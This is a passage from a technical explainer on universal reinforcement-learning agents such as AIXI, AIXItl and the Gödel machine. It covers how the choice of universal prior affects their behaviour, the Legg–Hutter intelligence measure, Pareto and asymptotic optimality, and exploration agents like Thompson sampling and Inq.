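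The word "prior" is therefore a little misleading, because the damage comes from how the designer writes down the machine. AIXI depends only on what the machine computes, while AIXItl also depends on what a formal system can prove about the machine, which can differ between two descriptions of the same function. Leike calls the formal system "just another point of failure" because AIXItl is still vulnerable to the indifference and dogmatic priors as well.

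AIXItl can't recover through experience. It completes its proof search before it receives any percept, so no reward can add a program to the list. By contrast, one forced pull of the better arm was enough to free the dogmatic agent, because the reward ruled out the punishing environment. More computing power allows AIXItl a larger n and a longer search, but the list stays empty.

With no verified programs, there is no highest claim, and Leike concludes that the prior prevents AIXItl from taking any action. A designer could add a default action, but the agent would then repeat it forever. If the default were to pull arm A of the earlier bandit, the agent would earn a reward of 0.3 per step. Unlike the dogmatic agent, it would keep pulling A even if A stopped giving rewards.

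The guarantee that AIXItl does at least as well as every agent it can verify still holds, because there are no such agents. Hutter expected AIXItl to behave more and more like AIXI as its limits grow, and the Gödel prior is a counterexample.

### A stronger proof system

A designer who trusts PA could add "q never halts" as a new axiom. The stronger system proves that U and U′ always give the same output, so it can verify on U′ any program it can verify on U. The same would happen with the usual axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is consistent.

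This solves the problem for only one machine. The stronger system can't prove its own consistency either, so a new machine that searches for a contradiction in that system blocks it in the same way. Leike notes that the theorem extends to every formal system that can't prove its own consistency. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to some very weak systems, but AIXItl needs one strong enough to reason about programs and their expected rewards.

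So whoever chooses second can always win, whether that is an opponent choosing the machine or a designer choosing the proof system. The opponent can also block many proof systems with one machine. A machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory works against set theory and every weaker system, because set theory proves everything the weaker systems prove.

In practice, a designer who can inspect U′ would notice that it runs a pointless search that never affects the output, and would delete it. This makes the Gödel prior a less worrying design error than the dogmatic prior, because inspection can't settle whether the dogmatic prior's threat of hell is real.

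Leike requires only that q never halts and that PA can't prove this, so q needn't be a search for contradictions. For an agent with a fixed proof limit, it's enough that any such proof is too long. Suppose q searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture states that there is no such number. If it is true but its shortest proof in PA is too long, AIXItl's list is empty for that n. A designer who took the conjecture for granted might think such a check harmless.

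### Weaker demands on the proofs

Gödel's theorem applies because the verification condition covers every step of an endless life. An agent with a known lifetime of m steps could require claims to be honest only up to step m. PA can prove that q doesn't halt within m computing steps, since the proof can list them all, so programs would pass again if n were large enough. The Gödel prior therefore depends on an unlimited horizon for its proofs, unlike the indifference theorem, which depends on a limited horizon for rewards.

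An agent with an endless life could instead look for a new proof at each step, covering only the claim made at that step. If the claim is below the true value by some margin, finitely many environment programs and future steps are enough to support it. In Hutter's version, which omits the division, PA can therefore prove the claim by a finite calculation. However, the agent would have to search for a proof before every action. A proof that writes out the run of q also gets longer the longer the agent runs, so a fixed n would eventually be too small.

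### An approximation without proofs

The more thorough reply is to drop the proofs. Leike considers AIXItl "needlessly complicated" because a simpler method can approximate AIXI. It runs all programs in parallel for longer and longer. Whenever it finds another program that prints a given history, it adds 2^(−program length) to that history's estimated weight. It estimates the value of each possible action from these sums. This is an anytime algorithm, which means we can stop it whenever we like and use its current answer.

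The estimates converge to the true values in ξ, but this isn't enough to find AIXI's exact choice. If two actions both have a value of 0.5, their estimates might keep overtaking each other forever as they approach 0.5, so the apparent best action would keep changing. Deciding whether two values are exactly equal is harder than finding the larger of two different values.

Leike avoids this problem by accepting actions within some small ε of the best. For example, the algorithm can keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by more than ε/2. Once the estimates have nearly settled, such a switch can't be followed by a switch back, so the choice eventually stops changing. This makes ε-optimal AIXI "limit computable", meaning a program can produce a sequence of answers that eventually settles on a correct one, although the program can't detect when that has happened.

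The method works on U′ because it only runs programs and never proves anything about them. Each run includes some steps of q, which take time but don't affect the output. The approximation therefore converges to the same values on U′ as on U. Leike also points out that limiting the method's computing resources gives a computable agent, and that this agent, unlike AIXItl, approaches AIXI as the limit grows.

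The agent gives up the assurance, which AIXItl's proofs provide, that no claimed value is too high. An estimated value is the ratio of two sums that both grow over time, so the estimate can fall as well as rise. Suppose the programs found so far give 0.02 for the reward and 0.05 for the weight of the history, for an estimate of 0.4. Further programs that print the history but predict little reward might raise the sums to 0.03 and 0.10, which would lower the estimate to 0.3. An agent that stopped at the first estimate would have overrated the action, with no warning.

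Proofs can still save time. Leike suggests speeding up the approximation with Hutter search, which looks for programs that provably compute the same function faster. If the search finds none, the agent can run the slow program it started with. When the facts it needs are unprovable, this agent is slower but can still act, whereas AIXItl cannot.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also starts with a program it can run, and it can rewrite any part of that program. The machine and the Gödel prior both take their names from Gödel's work, but the machine is a design for an agent and has nothing to do with the choice of universal prior. The initial program has two parts. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, what the designer knows about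 the environment, and a utility function that measures success.

The machine searches for a rewrite of its code and a proof that making the rewrite now leads to higher utility than keeping the current code and searching further. When it finds both, it makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof search itself. Since searching further includes everything the search might find later, Schmidhuber argues that each rewrite is the best available choice, not just a local improvement. This conclusion assumes that the axioms are consistent.

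Schmidhuber acknowledges that, because of incompleteness, even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements whose usefulness it can't prove. A machine with limited resources must also ignore those whose proofs take too much time or space. He adds that one can construct "pathological" environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any rewrite useful. This doesn't trouble him, since he thinks humans can't do much either if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists.

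The case of U′ partly counts against that defence. A person who trusts PA can see at once that the search for a contradiction makes no difference, although PA can't prove it. But the person relies on an extra assumption, which a designer could also have given the machine as an axiom.

Leike directs the theorem at AIXItl, but we can infer a similar result for the Gödel machine. Suppose its utility is the total reward it receives, except that utility is 0 whatever it does if q ever halts. Since q never halts, this utility equals total reward. But PA proves that if q halts, a rewrite and its alternative both have utility 0, so the rewrite isn't better. A proof that some rewrite is better would therefore also prove that q never halts. If the machine's axioms, like PA, can't prove that, it never rewrites itself. It can't change its axioms either, because that would also be a rewrite.

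The consequences are much milder than for AIXItl. A Gödel machine that proves nothing keeps acting on its initial learning algorithm, so it performs as well as that algorithm, apart from the time it spends on the search. The inferred result also depends on the exact rule for rewriting. Schmidhuber describes a relaxed version in which the machine needs to prove only that a rewrite doesn't make things worse. If q halted, the two utilities would be equal and the relaxed rule would be satisfied, so the machine needs a real argument only for the case in which q runs forever. Blocking this version would require a different utility function.

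Proving that one option is better than another can also be far easier than proving that a program will always be honest. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a Gödel machine starts by running AIXItl in an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. If the machine's axioms describe the lever, a short proof may show that it should interrupt AIXItl's long initial search and start pressing. With ordinary total reward as its utility function, the machine could do this even if AIXItl were running on U′ and AIXItl's search would never verify anything.

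## How the prior decides which agent counts as intelligent or optimal

To say that any of these agents performs badly, we need a standard for comparing agents across many environments. The best-known standard, Legg–Hutter intelligence, averages an agent's performance over environments, weighted by a universal prior. The choice of prior therefore affects both what an agent does and how we judge it.

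### A score averaged over all environments

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of its performance over all environments. As Legg and Veness (2011) recount in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Hutter had surveyed about 70 informal definitions and summed them up as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". For a universal prior w, the score of a policy π is

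Υ(π) = sum over all ν of w(ν) × (value of π in ν at the start of its life)

This sum is the value of π in the universal mixture ξ. AIXI maximises that value by definition, so no policy can score higher than AIXI on a test that uses AIXI's own prior.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is "balanced Pareto optimal", which means no other policy has a higher weighted average value. Leike shows that this is equivalent to having maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence, so it is not a second argument in AIXI's favour.

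In the earlier example with a trap, lever A always gives a reward of 0.5, while lever B gives 1 in the rich environment and 0 in the poor one. Which policy scores higher depends on the weights the prior assigns to the two environments.

| Policy | Score if the rich environment has weight 0.4 | Score if it has weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always pull B | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each prior gives the higher score to the policy that a Bayesian agent with that prior follows.

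Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, though they also wrote that *Universal Intelligence* does not depend on any subjective criteria. They reported that the ranking of simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. Leike and Hutter investigated the effects of unnatural choices.

### The range of possible scores

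No policy can score exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains both hell and its opposite, heaven, which always gives reward 1, whatever the agent does. The policy with the lowest score minimises expected reward in the test's mixture, and Leike and Hutter call it AIXI's "twin sister". Scoring that low is as hard as scoring as high as AIXI, because replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns a reward minimiser into a maximiser.

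No program computes AIXI's policy, but computable policies can come as close to its score as we like. A program can store AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table, then repeat one fixed action. With discount weights of 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, storing 44 steps brings the score within 0.01 of AIXI's. With two possible percepts at each step, the table has about 18 trillion entries. The same method works for the twin.

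There can be wide gaps between the lowest and highest scores. In an example from Leike and Hutter, the environment ν leads to heaven if the agent's first action is α and to hell if it is β. By the mixing lemma,

ξ′ = 0.999ν + 0.001ξ

is a universal mixture. A policy that starts with α scores 0.999 × 1 plus 0.001 times its score under ξ, which is more than 0.999. A policy that starts with β scores 0.999 × 0 plus the same kind of remainder, which is less than 0.001. No deterministic policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999.

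On this test, an agent that takes α and then does nothing forever scores higher than an agent that takes β and then acts as well as possible in every other environment. Nothing an agent does after its first action can change its score by as much as 0.001.

In his thesis, Leike also considers policies that randomise, whose scores fill the gap. An agent that flips a coin for its first action scores about 0.5. In general, a policy that follows AIXI with some probability and its twin otherwise can get any score between theirs.

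### An AIXI that scores close to the minimum

Leike and Hutter prove that on any such test, some version of AIXI scores within ε of the minimum, for any ε above zero. A policy that follows a long enough table of the twin's actions scores within ε/2 of the minimum. This policy is computable, so under some dogmatic prior, AIXI's value differs from the policy's by less than ε/2 in every environment. The same bound holds for the test's mixture of environments, so AIXI scores less than ε above the minimum.

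For ε = 0.02 and the discount weights above, copying the twin for 44 steps is enough. During those steps, AIXI takes the actions that minimise expected reward under the test's prior, even though each is the only optimal action under AIXI's own prior.

### A test that a given AIXI fails

The designer can also leave AIXI alone and choose the test. Take any deterministic version of AIXI and let a be its first action. Build an environment ν that leads to hell if the first action is a and to heaven if it is anything else, and let the test use

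ξ′ = (1 − ε)ν + εξ

AIXI earns no reward in ν, so it scores at most ε. Every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that avoids a on its first step and then acts at random scores at least 0.99.

The proof shows that the measure cannot give a fixed ranking of agents unless we restrict the choice of prior. It is not evidence that AIXI is worse than other agents, because it uses only AIXI's first action, so the same kind of test exists against every deterministic policy.

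Legg and Veness expected very powerful agents such as AIXI to score highly on any reference machine if they could first train on sample environments. If action a earned nothing in sample after sample, an AIXI with an ordinary prior would have good reason to start with a different action, so training should help it. But a dogmatic AIXI could keep following its fixed policy throughout training, as long as that policy earned enough reward.

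### A test on which doing nothing is nearly optimal

Leike and Hutter also show that any computable policy π, even "do nothing", scores within ε of the maximum on some test. The test uses a dogmatic prior for π. π scores this well because AIXI has the highest score on that test, and AIXI's value differs from π's by less than ε in every environment.

π's score can still be low. In the version of the dogmatic mixture from Leike's thesis, π scores exactly what it scored under the original mixture, because each punishing copy gives π the same reward as the environment it copies. If π does nothing and scored 0.1 under the original mixture, it still scores 0.1, but the dogmatic mixture lowers the scores of better policies so that none scores above 0.1 + ε.

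A test like the one with heaven and hell can give "do nothing" a score close to 1 by sending the agent to heaven if it does nothing at the first step, and to hell otherwise. But every policy that starts by doing nothing then gets a similar score, including policies that do a great deal later. The dogmatic test separates "do nothing" even from these policies, if they become active while much of the reward is still to come.

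### Hibbard's earlier argument

Bill Hibbard identified the underlying problem six years before Leike and Hutter. His *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009) proves that one environment can dominate the measure unless we constrain the UTM.

Hibbard's machine gives any chosen environment μ a weight of one half, just as the earlier machine did for a strange environment with a one-bit program. But it can add eight bits, rather than one, to every program for the old machine, so all other environments together weigh less than 0.008. An agent's score is then half its value in μ plus less than 0.008, and adding more bits makes this remainder as small as we like.

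Hibbard's extended version of the paper (2008) applies this to AIXI. A finite table of AIXI's possible actions during its first steps is enough to build an environment that gives AIXI a reward of 0 at each of those steps and gives some other agent a reward of 1. If the table covers 44 steps and the discount weights are as above, AIXI scores less than 0.013 on Hibbard's machine and the other agent scores at least 0.495. Leike and Hutter's version needs only one action because that action has permanent consequences.

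Hibbard also points out that on any machine, finitely many environments determine all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. A lucky choice in a simple environment can therefore outweigh skill in many complex ones. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), by Samuel Allen Alexander, makes the same criticism and suggests that environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the score. That figure can't hold for every machine, because every program is longer than 100 bits on the machine behind the indifference prior for a lifetime of 100 steps.

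Removing all bias does not solve the problem either. Hibbard considers finite environments that never return to an earlier state, and gives equal weight to all those with the same number of states. He proves that every agent then has the same score, the average of the possible rewards. For every environment that gives a reward of 0 for some action in some state, an otherwise identical one gives 1. Because the state never recurs, the agent cannot know which of the two it is in when it chooses the action.

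Hibbard noted that a UTM could produce a similar tie if the measure added up the weights of all programs instead of counting each environment once. The indifference prior produces such a tie for agents with a finite lifetime. A useful measure therefore has to favour environments in which the past helps to predict the future. But weighting by program length doesn't ensure a sensible balance among these environments, as Hibbard showed with his machine. He proposed using an ordinary programming language with numerical operations as the reference machine.

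### A symmetric prior

One way to restrict the prior is to fix the score of an agent that acts at random. Legg and Veness did this in a practical test that runs agents in randomly sampled programs. The first bit of each program determines whether the test reverses the sign of all rewards. Rewards range from −100 to 100, and a random agent averages 0. If rewards ranged from 0 to 1 instead, the test would replace each reward r with 1 − r, and a random agent would average one half.

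The reason is that every environment now has a mirror image of equal weight. Any agent that ignores rewards, including one that does nothing, acts the same way in both, and its two rewards at each step add up to 1.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) proved that, with a suitable encoding of histories, we can modify any UTM so that each environment has the same complexity as its mirror image. With such a UTM and rewards between −1 and 1, agents that ignore rewards score 0. An agent that mistakes rewards for punishments and vice versa gets the negative of the score it would otherwise get. Alexander and Hutter offer this symmetry as one answer to Leike and Hutter's question about which properties a UTM ought to have.

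Symmetry gives the scale a meaningful midpoint and prevents "do nothing" from scoring close to 1. But "do nothing" can still come close to the highest score any policy can get, because a symmetric test can give all policies nearly the same score. Suppose α leads to heaven and β to hell in one environment, and the reverse holds in its mirror image. If each environment has a weight of 0.4995 and a symmetric mixture has the remaining 0.001, every policy scores between 0.4995 and 0.5005.

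A symmetric test can also be biased against sensible learning. Consider an agent with two actions that repeats an action after a reward of 1 and switches after a reward of 0. Let the test give almost all its weight, in equal parts, to these two environments:

| | First reward, for either action | Repeating the first action leads to | Switching leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 1 | Hell | Heaven |
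| Mirror image | 0 | Heaven | Hell |

The agent ends up in hell both times. With the same discount weights, the first step carries a tenth of the total weight, so the agent scores about 0.05. An agent that switches actions after a reward of 1 and repeats them after a reward of 0 scores about 0.95, and doing nothing still scores 0.5. Alexander and Hutter also describe machines that treat all ways of renaming the actions equally. That symmetry would rule out a preference for α over β, but not this example, because a repeated action is still repeated after renaming.

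The practical results are more encouraging. Legg and Veness used a very simple programming language as their reference machine, and in runs of 100,000 steps the agents ranked in the expected order. An approximation of AIXI came first, followed by an agent that tracked only the average reward of each action, and then the random agent. Minor changes to the machine left the results qualitatively the same. But Legg and Veness acknowledge that this is a single data point, since they tried only one reference machine and small variations of it. It suggests that a simple machine can give a reasonable ranking, but doesn't rule out machines that give unreasonable ones.

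### Pareto optimality

Since the trouble comes from the weights, we might prefer a standard that doesn't use any, such as Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal under every universal prior.

Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. If another policy does better than π in some environment, the two must act differently after some history that both can reach. The class also contains a "buddy environment" of π, which reproduces the percepts in that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the action π would take and reward 0 forever otherwise. The other policy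 does worse than π there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment.

For example, let π always pull arm A of the earlier bandit, where A gives a reward of 0.3 and B gives 0.9. A rival that pulls A ten times and then switches to B does better in that bandit. The buddy environment gives a reward of 0.3 for each of the first ten pulls. From the eleventh pull on, it always gives 1 if that pull was A and always gives 0 if it was B. With the discount weights used above, about 35 percent of the total weight remains after ten pulls, so π scores about 0.35 more than the rival in the buddy environment.

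The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because its program has to store only one finite history and one action. Leike's thesis extends the proof to policies that randomise. After some history, π must take some action with a higher probability than the rival does, and the buddy environment rewards that action.

Pareto optimality can still rule out policies in a small class of environments. If the class contains only two bandits, and arm B gives more reward than arm A in both, then "always pull A" is not Pareto optimal, because "always pull B" does better in each. But each buddy environment can be built with finitely many states, so every policy is Pareto optimal even in the class of partially observable Markov decision processes with finitely many states.

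The proof doesn't depend on how plausible the buddy environment is. A policy that fails in every ordinary task is still Pareto optimal, because an environment could be built specifically to reward it. To discount such environments, we would have to assign weights to environments, which brings back the choice of prior.

### Optimality relative to a prior

AIXI remains optimal relative to its own prior, so Leike and Hutter describe it as a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of UTM. Alexander and Hutter suggest that this dependence could be useful, because there may be many kinds of intelligence. For instance, a UTM on which chess-related environments have short programs would give a measure of chess ability.

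AIXI also does well by priors that differ only slightly from its own. Suppose the test uses ξ, while the agent maximises value in ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ. Compared with the best policy for ξ, the agent can accept a loss in the ξ part of its mixture only if it gains at least as much in the ρ part. That gain is at most q′, because values lie between 0 and 1. So

maximum score on ξ − the agent's score on ξ ≤ q′/q

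With q = 0.999 and q′ = 0.001, the agent scores within about 0.001 of the maximum. For the 2015 dogmatic mixture with ε = 0.01, q is 0.005 and q′ is 0.5, so the bound on the gap from the maximum is 100, which guarantees nothing because scores never exceed 1.

Even a small bound applies only to the average over environments, so the agent may still do badly in the true environment. Leike argues that, of the notions of optimality he considers, only asymptotic optimality is objective, achievable in general environments, and not trivially true of every policy.

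## Failure under every universal prior, and the cost of added exploration

Asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on a prior, but AIXI doesn't achieve it under any universal prior. A bad prior, such as the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI fail at an ordinary task. Even under a good prior, AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments and then misses a better option forever. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) recounts Hutter's earlier conjecture that AIXI is asymptotically optimal at least on average over time. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) disproved this for every prior that the designer fixes at the start.

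### A safe reward and a costly route

Leike presents the proof using an environment μ with two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of ½. "Explore" sends the agent on a route that gives no reward and eventually returns to the start. The route is longer the later the agent sets out, so that a trip starting at step t uses up all but 1/t of the remaining discount weight. With weights of 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, a trip takes 44 steps if it starts at step 100 and 66 steps if it starts at step 1,000.

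The best policy in μ is to stay forever, which has a value of ½. Because μ is deterministic, its weight never drops below its prior weight w(μ) while the agent is in it, so AIXI's estimate of the value of staying forever is always at least w(μ)/2. AIXI chooses the policy with the highest estimate, so its estimate of its own value is also at least w(μ)/2. If AIXI set out on the route infinitely often, its true value at the start of each trip would be at most 1/t, and by on-policy convergence its estimate would approach zero at those moments, which contradicts this bound. So AIXI must at some point make its last trip.

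For example, if μ has a prior weight of 0.01, AIXI's estimate of its own value never falls below 0.005. At step 400, a trip has a true value of at most 0.0025. Once AIXI's estimates are accurate to within 0.002, it can't start another trip.

Let t₀ be a step after the last trip, and let ν be an environment that behaves like μ until t₀ and then gives reward 1 whenever the agent explores. AIXI has the same experience in ν as in μ, so it stays forever and receives ½ per step. The best policy receives 1 per step from t₀ on, so AIXI falls short of the best value by ½ at every later step. ν is computable because its program needs only μ and the number t₀. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

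We choose the prior first and then build an environment in which AIXI fails, so the theorem doesn't imply that AIXI fails at any particular task under every prior. A sensible prior may still work well in most environments that interest us. But the same agent fails in more than one environment, because it misses any improvement that appears on the route after t₀, whether one step or a million steps later.

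AIXI's decision to stay also makes sense given what it knows. It would lose almost all of its remaining discounted reward by making a trip, and it found nothing on any earlier trip. *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau's later article on the result, describes the behaviour as "still the most rational one".

### Rothschild's shopkeeper

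In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), the economist Michael Rothschild studied a simpler case, a shop that can charge one of two prices. The owner doesn't know the probability that a customer will buy at each price, but has a prior over these probabilities. The owner discounts future profits at a constant rate and sets prices to maximise expected profit, including the benefit of learning from each customer. Rothschild proved that this optimal plan can lead the owner to settle forever on the less profitable price.

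For example, suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.5, while lever B gives either 1 or 0 at each pull. B is good with probability ½. If it is good, it gives 1 on 80 percent of pulls, and otherwise on 20 percent. With discount weights of 0.9, 0.81 and so on, the optimal plan is to pull B until it has given 0 two more times than it has given 1, and then to pull A forever. By then, the probability that B is good is 1/17, and pulling B again would be worth about 0.476, compared with 0.5 for A.

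If B is good, the agent abandons it with probability (0.2/0.8)², or 1/16. One agent in sixteen therefore earns 0.5 per step when it could earn an average of 0.8, even though its prior gave the truth a probability of ½ and no action was dangerous.

A growing effective horizon would solve this problem, because the agent would eventually find another trial of B worthwhile. It doesn't help in Orseau's environment, because the route that sacrifices reward gets longer as the horizon grows.

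### Three kinds of asymptotic optimality

An agent that doesn't know its environment must explore, and it can't act optimally while exploring. Definitions of asymptotic optimality differ in how much exploration they allow in the long run. As before, an agent's shortfall is the best achievable value from the current history onwards minus the value of its policy.

- Strong asymptotic optimality means that the shortfall goes to zero with probability one.
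- Weak asymptotic optimality means that the average shortfall over all steps so far goes to zero with probability one.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean means that the expected shortfall at step t goes to zero as t grows.

Each condition must hold in every environment of the class. The examples below show how the definitions differ. In each, the agent has a shortfall of ½ at certain steps and none at others.

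| Steps with a shortfall of ½ | Strong | Weak | In mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only steps before 1,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | No | Yes | No |
| One random step between each power of two and the next | No | Yes | Yes |
| For each n, all steps from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺¹ with probability 1/n | No | No | Yes |

In the last row, bad stretches become rarer, but if the draws are independent, infinitely many of them occur with probability one. At the end of each bad stretch, the average shortfall since the first step is at least ¼, so the average does not converge to zero.

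All three definitions ignore any finite number of steps. An agent that does nothing for a million steps and then learns perfectly can satisfy each of them, as long as its idleness doesn't change what it can achieve later.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, if the discount weights are computable. Suppose that the action "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop choosing "down" many steps in a row, because it loses a fixed share of its value each time. With weights of 0.9, 0.81 and so on, a block of three steps is long enough for the proof. We can then change the environment so that "down" gives 1 forever once the agent has chosen it for a full block after the point where the policy stops doing so. The policy never discovers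 this, and its value stays at least ¼ below the optimum. The argument resembles Orseau's but applies to every deterministic policy, Bayesian or not.

Weak asymptotic optimality is possible for some discount weights. An agent has to explore for an entire effective horizon to come within ε of the best value in every environment, and it has to do so infinitely often in case the environment has changed. It can do this and still be weakly asymptotically optimal if the horizon grows more slowly than time. But with weights of 1/t², the horizon for ε = 0.01 is about 99t, so an exploration that starts at step 100 lasts until about step 10,000 and takes up 99 percent of the agent's steps up to then. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal for weights of almost exactly this form.

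This limits the benefit of a growing horizon, which helped Bayesian agents in processes without traps. Weights proportional to e^(−√t)/√t are a compromise. For ε = 0.01, they give a horizon of about 940 steps at step 10,000 and about 9,200 steps at step 1,000,000. The horizon grows without limit, but between these two steps it falls from 9 percent of the agent's age to less than 1 percent.

### Exploring for information

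Leike explains that a Bayesian agent such as AIXI learns to act well if some other policy generates a history with enough exploration. But the agent can't tell when to switch from exploring to maximising reward, because that depends on how close it is to the best value in the true environment, which it doesn't know. The agents that achieve asymptotic optimality therefore never permanently stop exploring.

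BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in his thesis in 2013, alternates between AIXI and an agent that seeks only information. The information-seeking agent chooses the policy that it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the environment the most, measured in bits, whatever reward this brings. BayesExp uses a threshold that slowly falls to zero and works as follows:

1. Calculate the most information that any policy can be expected to gain within the effective horizon.
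2. If this is above the threshold, follow the information-seeking policy for the whole horizon.
3. Otherwise, take one step as AIXI would.

The earlier example with a punishing copy of every bandit shows how this overcomes a dogmatic prior. After arm A had yielded 0.3, the agent assigned a weight of 0.01 to a harmless bandit, in which arm B yields 0.9, and 0.99 to its punishing copy. Pulling B would reveal which of the two is true, for an expected gain of about 0.08 bits. While the agent stays with A, the weights and the expected gain remain the same, but the threshold keeps falling. Once the threshold is below 0.08 bits, the agent pulls B despite the threat of losing all reward, because reward plays no part in the decision to explore.

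The threshold also limits how much time exploration takes. If the prior's total uncertainty is 10 bits and the threshold is 0.01 bits, the agent can expect roughly 1,000 exploration phases at most before it runs out of uncertainty to remove. At 44 steps each, they take 44,000 steps, or 4.4 percent of a life of a million steps. Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the horizon never shrinks and grows more slowly than time, and the threshold falls slowly enough.

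*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes a version of BayesExp that accepts nearly optimal actions. This version keeps the guarantee and, like ε-optimal AIXI, is limit computable.

### Acting on a random hypothesis

Thompson sampling explores without measuring information. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. William Thompson proposed the idea for bandits in 1933, and Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved in 2016 that it is asymptotically optimal in mean in every countable class of environments, for any discount weights.

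Leike explains why by dividing the environments the agent might draw into three groups. Some have a best policy that is also nearly best in the true environment, so drawing them does little harm. Others predict more reward than the agent can really get, and following their policies exposes the error. The rest predict too little reward. Following their policies may not expose the error, but the agent finds evidence against them when it draws a better environment and receives more reward than they predicted. The true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent continues to draw good policies from time to time.

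In the dogmatic example, the agent draws the harmless bandit about once in every 100 draws. If each draw lasts 44 steps, the agent pulls B after about 4,400 steps on average. The reward of 0.9 then rules out the punishing copy. Until that point the agent earns 0.6 less per step than it could, so it loses about 2,600 in total. AIXI with the same prior loses 0.6 per step forever.

The guarantee holds for every prior, but a designer can choose a prior that makes the wait much longer without changing AIXI's behaviour. The class of lower semicomputable environments contains the dogmatic mixture ξ′, so a prior can give ξ′ a weight of 0.999 and divide the remaining 0.001 among its parts as before. The average of all these environments is still ξ′. But the Thompson sampling agent follows the dogmatic policy whenever it draws ξ′, so it now draws the harmless bandit only once in 100,000 draws and waits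 about 4.4 million steps on average. Leike uses the same construction to make Thompson sampling score almost as well as AIXI on AIXI's own prior.

Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal, because it commits to each sampled environment for several steps. It may follow a risky plan for a whole horizon when abandoning the plan after one step would be better, and it does so infinitely often.

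### Optimism and Inq

In 2012, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proposed another remedy, an optimistic agent that acts as if the true environment were the most rewarding one that still fits its experience. In the dogmatic example, the agent can expect 0.9 per step in the harmless bandit and only 0.3 in its copy, so it pulls B at once. The weights of 0.01 and 0.99 make no difference, because the agent ignores how probable an environment is as long as it is still possible.

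When an optimistic agent considers finitely many deterministic environments, each trial either yields the reward it predicted or rules out an environment, so with 100 environments, at most 99 trials can fall short. In an infinite class, there may always be another environment that offers a higher reward, so the agent has to start with a finite part of the class and add the rest gradually, in an order the designer must choose. That order doesn't affect the agent's eventual performance, but like a prior, it affects how soon the agent reaches it.

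Strong asymptotic optimality requires an agent that randomises. The proof against deterministic policies relies on a time step after which the policy never again explores for long enough. A randomising agent can avoid such a cut-off by keeping a small chance of exploring at every step, and the expected loss shrinks as that chance shrinks. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter used this idea in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) for their agent Inq, short for "inquisitive reinforcement learner". Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and its value approaches the best achievable value with probability one in every computable environment, including those with random outcomes.

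| Agent | Kind of asymptotic optimality | Condition on the effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Weak | Grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | None |
| Inq | Strong | Stays below a fixed limit |

The proof for Inq requires a bounded horizon because the agent must learn to predict as far ahead as its horizon. If the horizon keeps growing, it may grow faster than the agent can learn about more distant consequences. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Inq is also incomputable, for much the same reason as AIXI. Any agent with this optimality guarantee must be incomputable.

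### What exploration costs when the prior is good

All this exploration is wasteful if the prior was already reasonable. Leike illustrates this with a class of n bandits, each with n + 1 arms. The first arm always gives a reward of 1 − ε. In each bandit, a different one of the other arms gives a reward of 1, and the rest give 0.

Let n = 100 and ε = 0.01, and suppose the agent gives each bandit the same weight and lives for 100 steps. The Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward under the prior, always pulls the first arm. It earns 99, while an agent that knew the best arm would earn 100. In general, the Bayes-optimal policy earns εn less than that agent.

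Thompson sampling draws one of the 100 bandits and pulls the arm that would pay 1 there. It usually gets nothing, eliminates that bandit and draws another. If it draws again after every failed pull, it makes 49.5 wrong pulls on average and loses about 50, or roughly n/2 in general. It never pulls the first arm, which pays 99 percent of the maximum, because that arm isn't the best in any of the bandits.

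The comparison depends on the agent's lifetime. Always pulling the first arm loses 0.01 per step, so it takes 4,950 steps to lose as much as Thompson sampling loses in its search. If the agent lived longer than that, the Bayes-optimal policy would also search for the best arm. With discount weights of 0.9, 0.81 and so on, it would never search, because the horizon is constant and the search would always lose more than it could gain within it.

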